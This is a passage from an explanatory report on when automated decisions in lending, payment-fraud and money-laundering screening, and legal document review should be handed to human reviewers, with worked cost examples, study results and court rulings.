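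Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider made payment worse. Suppliers may have accepted that deliberately, since orders grew 68% more among those with the slider. But that difference is surprisingly large for such a short period, and the order data came largely from customers' own projections, so it is weak evidence that the extra risk was worth taking.

There is also some doubt about why the slider helped. Andrew Sutherland's critique, *Technology is changing lending*, notes that suppliers departed from the model mostly for newer customers, not for those they had known for years. He suggests that the slider may simply have drawn attention to the credit limit. Costello and colleagues reply to the first point that suppliers investigate new customers most thoroughly, and that the model has the least payment history for them. That is plausible, but the experiment can't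 separate the two explanations.

A Chinese small-business lender relied on people until 2020, switched to AI alone in 2021, and in mid-2023 brought loan officers back to decide with the AI's advice, according to the slides *The Value of Man in AI and Man*. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2025) that officers added more profit when decisions drew on soft information, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the business, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's advice, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

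These studies support referring an application when a person can get information the model lacks, more than when the predicted risk is high. Two applicants may both have a 15% estimated risk of default, one because of a long record of missed payments and the other because of almost no record at all. An underwriter can ask the second for rent receipts but can add little to the model's information about the first. The same reasoning supports sending a prescription renewal to a doctor when a blood test is missing. It also suits lenders with far more customers than staff, like the suppliers in the slider experiment, which averaged more than 7,000 customers each.

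### What a 91% automation rate measures

Upstart, an American company whose AI assesses borrowers for banks and investors, reported that 91% of its loans in the third quarter of 2025 needed no human intervention on its part, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. The quarterly figures in Stock Analysis' *Upstart Holdings, Inc. (UPST)* range from 89% to 92%. Home loans are much harder to automate. On its *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company said that just over a quarter of them were automated, and that they took an average of six days from application to signing.

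The 91% is a share of loans made, so it leaves out everyone who didn't get one and can't be read as coverage. Stock Analysis lists a conversion rate of 20.6% for the same quarter, or about one loan for every five rate requests. Out of 1,000 requests, about 187 became fully automated loans and 19 became loans that needed some human work. The other 794 people either didn't qualify or didn't go ahead, and the automation rate can't show how many of them the system rejected without human review.

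For the remaining 9%, human work in this kind of lending usually means checking documents that prove identity, income or employment. The figure counts only loans made, so all of these applicants got their loans. The person mostly checks whether the facts are true, while the model still assesses the credit risk.

That division fits Upstart's liabilities. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) lists cases in which the company may have to buy back a loan or compensate its owner, such as verified identity theft, a breach of what it promised about the loan, or a violation of lending law. Ordinary default isn't listed. Upstart loses money when loans it holds default, and poor results drive investors away, but a false identity can cost it the whole balance of a loan it has already sold. As with Freddie Mac's accepted loans, the firm that arranges the loan keeps more responsibility for the facts than for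 the credit judgement.

These payments came to $22.6 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from an immaterial amount a year earlier. Upstart gets the loans back, so not all of that is a loss, though a loan to an identity thief is worth little. Verifying and servicing unsecured loans cost another $40.8 million, or about 12.5% of the fees they brought in. That includes servicing work done after a loan is made, so checking applicants alone cost less.

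### Wrong refusals leave no evidence

A lender eventually learns which approved borrowers default, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't tell which of the machine's refusals were wrong.

Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $6,000 on each default. It should lend when the risk of default is below one in seven, or about 14%. Its model refuses 2,000 applicants, whose average risk it estimates at 20%. If that estimate is right, refusing them saved the lender $800,000. If their true risk was 10%, the lender gave up $600,000 in profit. The lender can't tell from its records which is true, because they don't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

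Checking a sample of refusals by hand doesn't solve this. A radiologist can go back and read scans that nobody read, and an independent doctor can compare a denied insurance claim with the terms of the plan. But an underwriter who rereads a refused loan application can only predict again whether the applicant would have repaid.

The lender can estimate the true default rate by lending to some of the people it would have refused. If it picks 200 of the 2,000 at random and the model's 20% estimate is right, about 40 will default and the test will lose $80,000. If the true rate is 10%, about 20 will default and the test will earn $60,000. A sample of 200 is large enough to distinguish the two rates fairly reliably. The lender should cap the size of these loans, because a loan also harms a borrower who can't repay it.

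Referral provides some of this evidence more cheaply, since underwriters approve some of the applicants the model refers. But those borrowers aren't typical of everyone referred. If an underwriter approves only applicants with excellent references from their landlords, and those references aren't in the model's data, the model will wrongly learn from their repayments that all referred applicants are safe. A later version might then approve people whom the underwriter would have turned down.

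The same gap affects the research. Random assignment gave the car lender's machine and its underwriters comparable applicants, but only loans that were made could default. Costello and colleagues had no direct record of refusals, so as a check they counted customers who disappeared from a supplier's records as refused, though some may simply have ordered nothing that month. Their main results contain a hint about hidden errors. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts to credit limits and fewer but larger increases, so their most valuable knowledge may have been about good customers whom the model underrated.

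### The legal cost of saying no

When a lender refuses a good borrower, it loses only profit, while the applicant may lose a house or a car. The lender also has legal duties. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, it generally must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific main reasons or explains how to request them. Telling applicants that they fell short of a qualifying score isn't specific enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes.

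Sending the notice is easy, but giving the true reasons can be difficult. A model may combine hundreds of facts, and different methods of ranking them by importance can produce different lists. The same duty applies when an underwriter refuses, so it adds work to refusals whether a person or a model makes them. A referral needs no adverse-action notice because the lender hasn't refused anyone yet. But the 30 days keep running, so a lender short of underwriters can't leave referred applications waiting indefinitely.

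European law treats automated decisions differently from human ones. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

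In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the bureau would deny having made a decision and the lender wouldn't be able to explain the score. After this ruling, having a bank employee sign off on whatever the score implies does little to keep the process outside Article 22.

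The court ruled in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated assessment used their data, and that a complex formula doesn't count as one. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets consumers ask for human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 to let a firm rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

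Giving refused applicants a right to human review on request costs lenders much less than referring every likely refusal to an underwriter. If 2,000 applicants are refused and 5% request a review, the lender pays for 100 reviews instead of 2,000. The other 1,900 refusals stand without human review, and those applicants may well include people who would have repaid.

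## Payment fraud and money-laundering alerts: more suspicious cases than people to check them

An American lender generally has 30 days to answer a loan application, so a referred application can wait for an underwriter, but a bank has to decide most payments within seconds. It can approve a payment, block it, or hold it until an analyst checks it. The number of suspicious payments changes from day to day while the team of analysts stays about the same size, so held payments form a queue.

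### A million payments and 2,000 reviews

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent, and its analysts can review 2,000 of them. As in the earlier payment example, letting a fraudulent payment through costs $1,000, blocking an honest one costs $100, a review costs $20, and analysts never make mistakes. The bank's model sorts the day's payments into five groups.

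| Payments | Chance of fraud | Fraudulent payments | Cost if approved | Cost if blocked | Cost if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90% | 270 | $270,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 400 | $400,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 200 | $200,000 | $180,000 | $40,000 |
| 3,000 | 3% | 90 | $90,000 | $291,000 | $60,000 |
| 993,700 | 0.004% | 40 | $40,000 | $99.4 million | $19.9 million |

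With enough analysts, the bank would review the three middle groups, or 6,000 payments a day. With only 2,000 reviews, the analysts should take the 10% group, where approving and blocking are both expensive and a review saves $70 a payment. Reviewing the more suspicious 40% group saves only $40 a payment, because the machine can block those payments fairly cheaply. The machine then blocks the two groups above the 10% group and approves the two below it.

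| Policy | Daily cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | $1,000,000 | 99.90% |
| Machine alone, blocking the top three groups | $373,000 | 99.74% |
| Machine blocks the top two groups, analysts review the 10% group | $233,000 | 99.92% |

Approving every payment is 99.9% accurate, but it is the most expensive policy in the table. Letting the machine decide alone costs 63% less but is less accurate, because blocking an honest payment lowers accuracy as much as approving a fraudulent one.

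Losses depend on which payments fall just inside or just outside the group that analysts review. If a slightly worse model swaps 100 fraudulent payments in the 10% group with 100 honest payments from the approved groups, only 200 payments in a million move and accuracy drops by 0.01 percentage points, but the daily cost rises by $100,000, or 43%. Reordering the 993,700 safest payments among themselves would change nothing. Real payments also vary in size, so a bank should rank them by expected loss.

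If the bank deferred all 6,000 payments anyway, the backlog would grow by 4,000 a day. By the end of the second day it would hold 8,000 payments, or four days' work. UK law lets banks delay a payment by up to four business days to investigate it if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). From the third day, the bank would have to release or refuse some new payments without reviewing them.

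### Which analyst gets which case

Analysts differ in skill, so a bank with a fixed team can also try to match cases to analysts. Testing this properly requires many analysts' decisions on the same cases. Such records are scarce, so researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, and at a Lisbon university simulated the decisions.

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) uses a public dataset of a million bank-account applications, generated from anonymised real ones. It adds 50 simulated analysts, whose chance of error depends on the details of each application. In each batch, the system declines the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, sends the next highest to analysts until the team reaches capacity, and accepts the rest.

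The researchers compared methods across 300 scenarios with different teams, workloads and absences. They counted each missed fraud as 1 and each wrongly declined application as about 0.05. The model alone had a weighted error total of 918. Randomly assigning the deferred cases to a mixed team lowered this to about 755. Two methods that predicted each analyst's mistakes and assigned cases accordingly did worse than random assignment, at 765 to 790. The researchers suspect the training data contained too few frauds to learn from. Those methods did better with some teams whose behaviour was easier to predict.

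The simulation also measured the effect of automation bias. Random assignment cost about 815 with a team of analysts heavily swayed by the model's score, compared with about 740 with a standard team. The bank would pay for the same number of reviews but get little more than half the benefit.

DeCCaF, a later method from *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), was better at matching cases to analysts. It trains one model to estimate the chance of fraud and another to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right on a given case. The second model needs only one analyst's decision per past case, which is what a bank would normally have. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, keeping the expected cost of errors down without exceeding any analyst's daily limit. Assigning cases one at a time can fill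 the best analyst's daily limit with cases that a colleague would have handled just as well.

The table shows the cost per 100 alerts when a missed fraud costs about 17.5 times as much as a wrong refusal. The two columns are for a system that flags 5% of honest applications and one that flags 15%.

| How the alerts are decided | 5% flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse them all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
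| Model decides them all | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random split between nine analysts and the model | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Each alert to whoever scores best, using a separate model of each analyst | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

DeCCaF reduced costs by an average of 8.4% across six scenarios, apparently relative to the separate-models method in the fourth row. It did significantly better than that method in five scenarios. In the sixth, where wrong refusals cost the least, it did no better than random assignment.

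These gains depend on how the researchers simulated all nine analysts. They chose how much the analysts' skills varied and required each one to do better on average than refusing every alert. They also gave the model and each analyst about a tenth of the alerts, so the experiment tests who should get each case but not how many cases a bank should defer. The cases were account applications, not payments.

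Alves and colleagues raise two practical problems. Some methods train the model to do well only on the cases it keeps, so it would do badly if half the team were absent and it had to decide the other cases too. Sending the hardest cases to the best analyst will also make that analyst's error rate look worse. To make comparisons fair, they suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases.

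### A break-even price for a review

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when to defer to a person. This technique uses past cases with known answers to turn a model's score into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The machine decides if the set for a payment contains only "honest" or only "fraud", and a person decides if it contains both or neither.

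The 90% figure has the same weakness as overall accuracy. When fraud is rare, a system can reach 90% even if its sets leave out the right answer for nearly every fraud. Across 15 public datasets, including credit scoring, card fraud and truck failures, the ordinary method's sets contained the right answer for only 30.5% of the rare, costly cases. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised that share to 92.2%.

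Singh and colleagues also derive the highest review cost at which deferral pays, assuming that reviewers are always right:

break-even review cost = (error cost per case without deferral − error cost per case with deferral) ÷ share of cases deferred.

In the worked example, reviewing the 10% group lowers the daily cost of errors from $373,000 to $193,000. Dividing the $180,000 difference by 2,000 reviews gives a break-even cost of $90 per review. The average for all three middle groups is $55, but a review in the 3% group is worth only $30. A bank that paid $40 per review would pass the test with all 6,000 reviews and still lose $10 on each one in the 3% group. A bank can use the formula to check whether a deferral scheme beats having none, but the cost rule is better for choosing which cases to defer.

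In the benchmark, a missed case cost 10 units, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5. A cost-aware version of the method averaged 0.313 units per case, 38.6% less than the 0.510 for a model that decided every case itself, using a threshold tuned to the same costs. However, a summary table in the same paper lists the tuned model at 0.340, which would make the saving only 8%.

The method also defers far too many cases for a payment team. With a separate threshold for each class, it sent an average of 38.3% of cases to people, and the summary table gives 71.9% for the cost-sensitive version. Singh and colleagues note that a queue stays stable only if deferred cases arrive more slowly than the team can review them. With a million payments and 2,000 reviews a day, that means deferring less than 0.2% of payments. Their suggestion to accept a higher error rate to shrink the queue is reasonable, but cutting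 deferrals from 38.3% to 0.2% would probably remove most of the benefit.

### When the bank has to refund the victim

The break-even cost of a review depends heavily on the cost of a missed case. When Singh and colleagues raised that cost from 5 units to 50, the break-even rose from 0.82 to 4.35. In October 2024, the UK similarly raised the cost of missing an authorised push payment (APP) scam, in which a fraudster tricks a customer into sending money.

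Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), describes the refund rules. The sending bank must refund eligible victims up to £85,000, normally within five business days, and the receiving bank pays half. The sending bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who didn't take enough care, though not if they were vulnerable in a way that contributed to the loss. The rules generally don't cover payments abroad, to crypto exchanges or between a customer's own accounts.

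Before the new rule, many large banks followed a voluntary code. Its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, other firms refunded 17%, and receiving banks generally paid nothing. The table applies those averages to a £5,000 scam, and assumes the claim is eligible under the new rule and the bank deducts nothing.

| Expected cost of a £5,000 scam | Before the rule | Under the rule |
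|---|---|---|
| Sending bank, member of the code | £3,400 | £2,500 |
| Sending bank, not a member | £850 | £2,500 |
| Receiving bank | £0 | £2,500 |

A receiving bank used to have little financial reason to check an incoming payment, but it now shares the cost of refunding scam victims. If a bank stands to lose £2,500, a £20 review by a reliable analyst is worthwhile when the chance of a scam is above 0.8%. For a sending bank that already refunded most victims, the cost of a scam may have fallen.

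Firms' responses broadly fit these incentives. Frontier Economics found the clearest effects in controls on incoming payments and among firms outside the old code. One such firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in new models, customer warnings and a system for holding risky payments. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scams cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of that difference may be catching up that would have happened without the rule.

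In the rule's first year, monthly losses were about 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. The rule covered all these firms at once, which left no comparison group for measuring how much of the fall it caused. The estimate counts only scams that victims reported within six months. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that this cutoff misses many romance and investment scams, which can run for months or years. Victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed.

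Banks refunded 65% of all APP losses, up from 54%. PSR (2026) gives a higher figure, 88% (£316 million) in the 18 months to March 2026, because it counts only claims that qualified for a refund. Customers made about 438,300 claims in that period, and 301,500 qualified. Banks rejected 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer hadn't taken enough care.

The rule also costs firms an estimated £44–56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. But some fraudsters seem to have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, and scams not yet reported fell in line with the others, the net effect ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefit is probably positive, since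 scams would likely have grown without the rule.

There is much less official data on the payments banks hold. The law allowing longer delays took effect on 30 October 2024 but, according to the FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024), doesn't oblige banks to use them. The PSR's dashboard counts claims and refunds, but not delayed payments or how many of them were legitimate. Frontier Economics found some extra friction, mainly on higher-risk payments, and no clear sign that people were using the payment system less. The gap in the data is serious because the refund rule raises banks' costs when they miss a scam but not when they hold a legitimate payment, which gives them a reason to hold too many.

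Holding a payment is much better than checking it afterwards, since sending banks recovered only 16% of the money in refundable claims. A hold also gives an analyst time to phone the customer and get information the model doesn't have. These calls can be difficult because the customer may still believe the fraudster. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* schedules a formal consultation for December 2026, which would be a good time to start collecting figures on held payments.

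### Alerts that the bank can't mark right or wrong

Banks also monitor payments for money laundering, the disguising of criminal income as legitimate money. As with fraud, software raises alerts and people review them. Scam victims usually complain eventually, so the bank learns which payments it should have stopped, but successful money launderers have no reason to complain. If analysts find an alert suspicious, the bank reports it to the authorities but rarely hears the outcome. It usually learns nothing more about alerts that analysts close. Banks therefore get less feedback on these decisions than lenders, who at least find out which of their approved borrowers default.

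Suppose analysts review 1,000 alerts, report 50 and close 950. A model trained on those decisions would close 600 of the alerts, including two that the analysts reported. Its selective error rate appears to be 0.3%, but that figure measures disagreement with the analysts. If they routinely overlook one kind of laundering, the model will learn to overlook it too, and the figure will stay low. Having a second analyst recheck a sample would catch carelessness but not a blind spot that both analysts share. The bank could also add test alerts modelled on schemes proven in court and count how many the model and the analysts close.

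Regulators generally expect a bank to be able to show why it closed an alert. If reading an alert takes five minutes and writing the explanation takes 15, the 950 closures take about 317 hours, including roughly 238 hours of writing. The backlog is also harder to clear than a queue of held payments, because the bank can release a payment it has no time to check but still needs a reason to close an unread alert.

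A model that closed 600 alerts on its own would save 200 hours, provided the regulator accepted its reasons. The regulator is unlikely to accept a low risk score as a reason, but might accept a record that the money came from the sale of the customer's house, with the documents attached. An AI that only drafted such explanations could save much of the writing time while analysts still decided every alert. Its value would depend on whether the drafts were accurate and whether analysts checked them.

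Banks do get some feedback on mule accounts, which receive stolen money and pass it on. When a scam victim makes a claim, the receiving bank can learn which account took the money and check whether it had closed an earlier alert on that account. The refund rule gives the bank a financial reason to do this.

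## Document review in lawsuits: proving that the unread documents can stay unread

Lawyers who leave documents unread in a lawsuit can check what they missed by reading a sample of them, whereas a bank rarely learns whether it was right to close a money-laundering alert.

In an American lawsuit, each side generally has to search its own files and hand over the relevant documents that the other side asks for, even if they damage its case. Americans call this discovery, and English lawyers call their similar system disclosure. Each side can hold back privileged documents, mostly confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice. So someone has to judge whether each document is relevant and, if so, whether it is privileged.

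Reviewing the documents is the most expensive part of producing them. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study by the American research institute RAND, examined 57 cases at eight very large companies. Review typically accounted for 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents, processing for 19% and collection for 8%. ComplexDiscovery's *Market Intelligence* estimates that review accounted for 62% of worldwide spending on the same three tasks in 2025, or about $12.2 billion. RAND's companies weren't a representative sample, so the two figures are only a rough guide to how far review's share has fallen.

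Faster reading won't bring the cost down much. RAND points out that even at 100 documents an hour, a reviewer has 36 seconds for each, in which a trained speed reader can skim 600 words and understand about half. Everlaw's *A Sprint to the Finish*, a planning guide from a software vendor, suggests 60 an hour as a starting point. In Robinson's (2026) *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey widens the gap*, about half of the 47 responses put on-site review by lawyers above $40 an hour. At $40 an hour and 60 documents an hour, each document costs about 67 cents to read, and a collection of 550,000 costs about $367,000.

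### Reading down a ranking

Technology-assisted review cuts that bill by choosing which documents people read. Lawyers first label some documents as relevant or not. A model trained on those labels ranks the rest by how likely they are to be relevant. Reviewers then read down the ranking until relevant documents become rare, and leave the rest unread.

In early versions of technology-assisted review, senior lawyers labelled one large sample at the start, according to MinterEllison's *AI and the evolution of document review and production*. In the newer version, continuous active learning, the model keeps learning from the reviewers' decisions and updates the ranking as they read. Cormack and Grossman's *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) describes a form that can start from a short description or a single relevant document.

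The cost rule applies to the stopping point. Finding each relevant document costs about $7 where one document in ten is relevant and $333 where one in 500 is. Suppose the reviewers stop after reading 50,000 documents, having found 19,000 relevant ones, and leave 500,000 unread. The unread documents are the accepted cases, since the machine has in effect classified them as irrelevant, as rule-out software classifies a scan as normal. Coverage is therefore 91% (500,000 of 550,000 documents).

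Lawyers judge the result by three measures. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the review found. Precision is the share of documents marked relevant that really are. Elusion is the share of unread documents that are relevant, so it is the selective error rate of this kind of review.

### The elusion test

To estimate elusion, lawyers read a random sample of the unread documents. Suppose they draw 1,500 of the 500,000 and find 3 relevant ones. That rate, 0.2%, implies about 1,000 relevant documents among all 500,000. The review found 19,000 of an estimated 20,000 relevant documents, so its estimated recall is 95%.

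But three documents is a small count, and another sample might have contained one or six. The 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.04% to 0.58%. At the upper limit, the review would have missed about 2,900 relevant documents, and recall would be only about 87%.

The table shows how that lower figure for recall depends on sample size. The last three rows assume that 0.2% of the sample is relevant.

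| Documents sampled | Relevant ones found | Missed documents, upper limit | Recall, lower limit | Cost of reading the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 4,600 | 81% | $270 |
| 1,500 | 3 | 2,900 | 87% | $1,000 |
| 6,000 | 12 | 1,750 | 92% | $4,000 |
| 15,000 | 30 | 1,430 | 93% | $10,000 |

The unread set can contain relevant documents even when a sample of it contains none. If the true elusion (the share of unread documents that are relevant) is 0.2%, a sample of 400 will contain no relevant documents 45% of the time.

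Increasing the sample from 1,500 documents to 6,000 costs another $3,000 and raises the lower limit on recall by about five points. Spending $6,000 more raises it by less than two points. Either sample costs far less than the $333,000 it would take to read the whole pile, but a bigger sample only improves the estimate of recall. To raise recall itself, reviewers have to read further down the ranking.

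Elusion can also mislead when lawyers quote it alone. If the unread pile held 5 million documents instead of 500,000, the same 0.2% would mean 10,000 missed documents and a recall of 66%.

### Was reading everything any better?

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, challenged many lawyers' assumption that reading every document was the safest method if a client could afford it. Their data came from a government-sponsored research exercise in which teams searched for documents that answered mock requests written by lawyers. The collection was 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. For comparison, law students and professional reviewers labelled samples by hand, and a senior lawyer ruled on the labels that teams disputed.

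| Average over five requests | Technology-assisted review | Manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |
| Share of the collection that people read | 1.9% | 100% (estimated from samples) |

Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests and judged 65% of them plainly relevant. One reviewer, working on a request about document destruction, had passed over an email that said "I'll be shredding 'till 11am".

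The study has limits, several of which the two researchers acknowledge. They chose two of the eleven teams because those seemed most likely to show an advantage, and Cormack had worked on one of them. That is enough to show that technology-assisted review *can* beat manual review, which is all they claim in the title, but not that it usually does. The difference in recall wasn't statistically significant. On one request the law students' precision was 5%, which may reflect poor preparation as much as the limits of manual review. People on Cormack's team read every document they produced, so the machine mainly chose what they read.

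Still, the study suggested that manual review is a poor gold standard, and other evidence supports this. RAND describes a test in which seven teams of lawyers, with similar training and the same instructions, reviewed the same 28,000 documents, which were divided into about 12,000 groups. One team marked 23% of the groups as relevant and another marked 54%.

### Language models as reviewers

A lawyer can give a language model a written description of what counts as relevant, and the model labels every document and gives reasons. In 2026, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave tested this on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. They compared Relativity's aiR for Review with a 24-person team using the software company's older active-learning tool. A document counted as relevant only if it bore on whether a company had complied with federal rules. To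 set the reference standard, an expert labelled 1,000 random documents and found 73 relevant. Keeling gives the following results in *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's website.

| | Team with active learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 64% | 88% |
| Precision | 39% | 29% |
| Elusion | 3% | 1% |
| Hours of human work | 1,123 | 18 |

In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data and concluded that the recall figures aren't comparable. The team's figure counts only documents that the tool ranked highly and a reviewer then marked relevant, while the language model's figure involves no human review. They calculated that the older tool put 71 of the 73 relevant documents (97%) in front of the reviewers, who then rejected 24 of those 71. If the same reviewers had screened the language model's choices,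 its recall would have dropped from 88% to about 60%.

The tool reached 97% by having people read three quarters of the collection, so the figure isn't very impressive. But the result shows that nearly all the losses were among documents that people had read.

This also explains why, as Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR*, the team's own quality check put recall at 100% when the true figure was 64%. The check was an elusion test, which samples only the unread documents, and most of the relevant documents the team missed were among those reviewers had read and rejected. The reviewers' mistakes also went back into the tool as training data. If reviewers in the worked example made mistakes at the same rate, they would reject about 9,700 relevant documents. Recall would be 64%, but the elusion test would still suggest 95%. The remedy is to have a senior lawyer also recheck a random sample of the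 rejected documents, without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

The expert's labels weren't perfect either. Keeling's team showed him the model's reasoning on 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the model had marked relevant, and he changed his mind on 10. Keeling counts this as a benefit of the tool. Cameron replies that nobody tested whether the reasoning was right or merely persuasive, which is a fair objection because automation bias affects clinicians. The team also didn't show the expert any arguments that documents he had marked relevant were irrelevant.

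Comparing 18 hours with 1,123 overstates the saving. The language model marked about 10,100 documents as relevant, of which only 29% were, and most clients would want someone to read those documents before handing them over. At 30 documents an hour, roughly the human team's pace, that would take another 340 hours. This reduces the saving from 98% to about 70%, which is still large.

Its value in money depends on a price that Relativity wouldn't give Cormack and Grossman when they asked about it. If reviewers cost $40 an hour and the lawyer who writes the instructions costs $400, the language model is cheaper than the team as long as the software costs less than about 54 cents a document. In the survey by Robinson (2026), in *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey puts GenAI review answers in lower per-document*, 18 of the 23 responses that priced both put AI review in a lower price band than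 on-site lawyers, and none put it higher. (Robinson also works for HaystackID, which sells such reviews.)

An older method may work as well and cost less. Cormack and Grossman trained a ranking model on 2,000 of the team's decisions, and it roughly matched the language model. Once the documents were prepared, training and running it took 8 seconds on ordinary hardware. They developed the method themselves, and the results come from one set of documents, so someone else should repeat the test. The method has a clear advantage for selective automation because it ranks every document. A lawyer can stop anywhere in the ranking, whereas aiR's categories allowed only two workable cut-offs.

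The two methods can also be combined. HaystackID's *Leveraging Hybrid Generative AI +Technology-Assisted Review Workflows to Reduce Review Populations* describes a case with nearly 900,000 documents, in which older ranking software cut the language model's work by over 90%. The company reports 95.58% recall and 90% precision, but these are a vendor's figures for a case it chose to publicise, and the Redgrave result is a reason to ask which piles it sampled.

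### What courts accept

American courts don't require a perfect search. Under the federal rules, a lawyer must certify that a response follows a reasonable inquiry, and discovery must be proportional to the needs of the case, including the amount at stake and the cost of the search. England also requires a reasonable and proportionate search. In the worked example, finding the last 1,000 relevant documents would cost $333,000. No fixed level of recall would suit every case, because spending that much would be absurd in a dispute over $200,000 but might be sensible in one over $2 billion.

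Judge Andrew Peck in New York gave the first published American approval of technology-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a discrimination case with about 3 million emails. Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* quotes him as saying that the goal is better recall and precision than another method would give, at a cost "proportionate to the 'value' of the case". In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck wrote that it was by then clear that courts would allow a party to use the technology if it wanted to. He also warned against holding it to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, because that would discourage its use.

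In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), an employee suing the city wanted the city to use technology-assisted review. Judge Peck agreed that it was generally the better method but refused to impose it, because the party with the documents may choose how to search them, provided the search is reasonable. The English High Court approved the technology the same year in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property*, a case with more than 3 million documents in which both sides had agreed to use it.

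Courts seem to be treating language models the same way. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (June 2026), the plaintiffs objected to LinkedIn's plan to use aiR and asked for details such as error rates and elusion estimates. According to *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, the court applied existing principles for technology-assisted review and rejected every objection. It would not order "discovery on discovery", meaning an inquiry into how the other side searched, unless the plaintiffs could point to a specific deficiency.

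That rule avoids a lot of expensive argument, but it makes a deficiency hard for the requesting side to show, because the best evidence is in documents it hasn't seen. An elusion sample costs about $1,000, so requiring the result would add little to the cost of a large case. WilmerHale suggests that parties who want such figures write the requirement into their agreement on electronic documents before discovery begins.

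The court also let LinkedIn discard documents that matched none of its search terms before the AI reviewed the rest. The plaintiffs hadn't challenged the terms. But search terms can miss many relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack recount an older study in which searchers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents but had found 20%. If search terms had removed 2 million documents from the worked example before review, and 0.1% of those were relevant, another 2,000 relevant documents would be missing and recall would be 86%. An elusion test that sampled only the documents the AI had processed would not detect these missing documents.

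The invented citations that have embarrassed many lawyers don't arise when AI only labels documents the parties already have. Other disputes over AI in discovery are about confidentiality and record-keeping. According to *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point* (Smith, 2026), the court in *Morgan v. V2X* barred the parties from uploading confidential material to an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids training on it. In December 2026 a Kansas judge went further in *Airbnb v. Tillman*. The defendant, who had no lawyer, gave an AI agent access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files and argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. According to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026), the judge ruled that giving the AI access to the files counted as submitting them.

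Another ruling concerned an expert witness whose team used AI to pick the documents she read. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), the court held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them. Such prompts also determine which documents go unread, so a firm that may have to defend leaving documents unread should save every version of its prompts.

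### Why people still read for privilege

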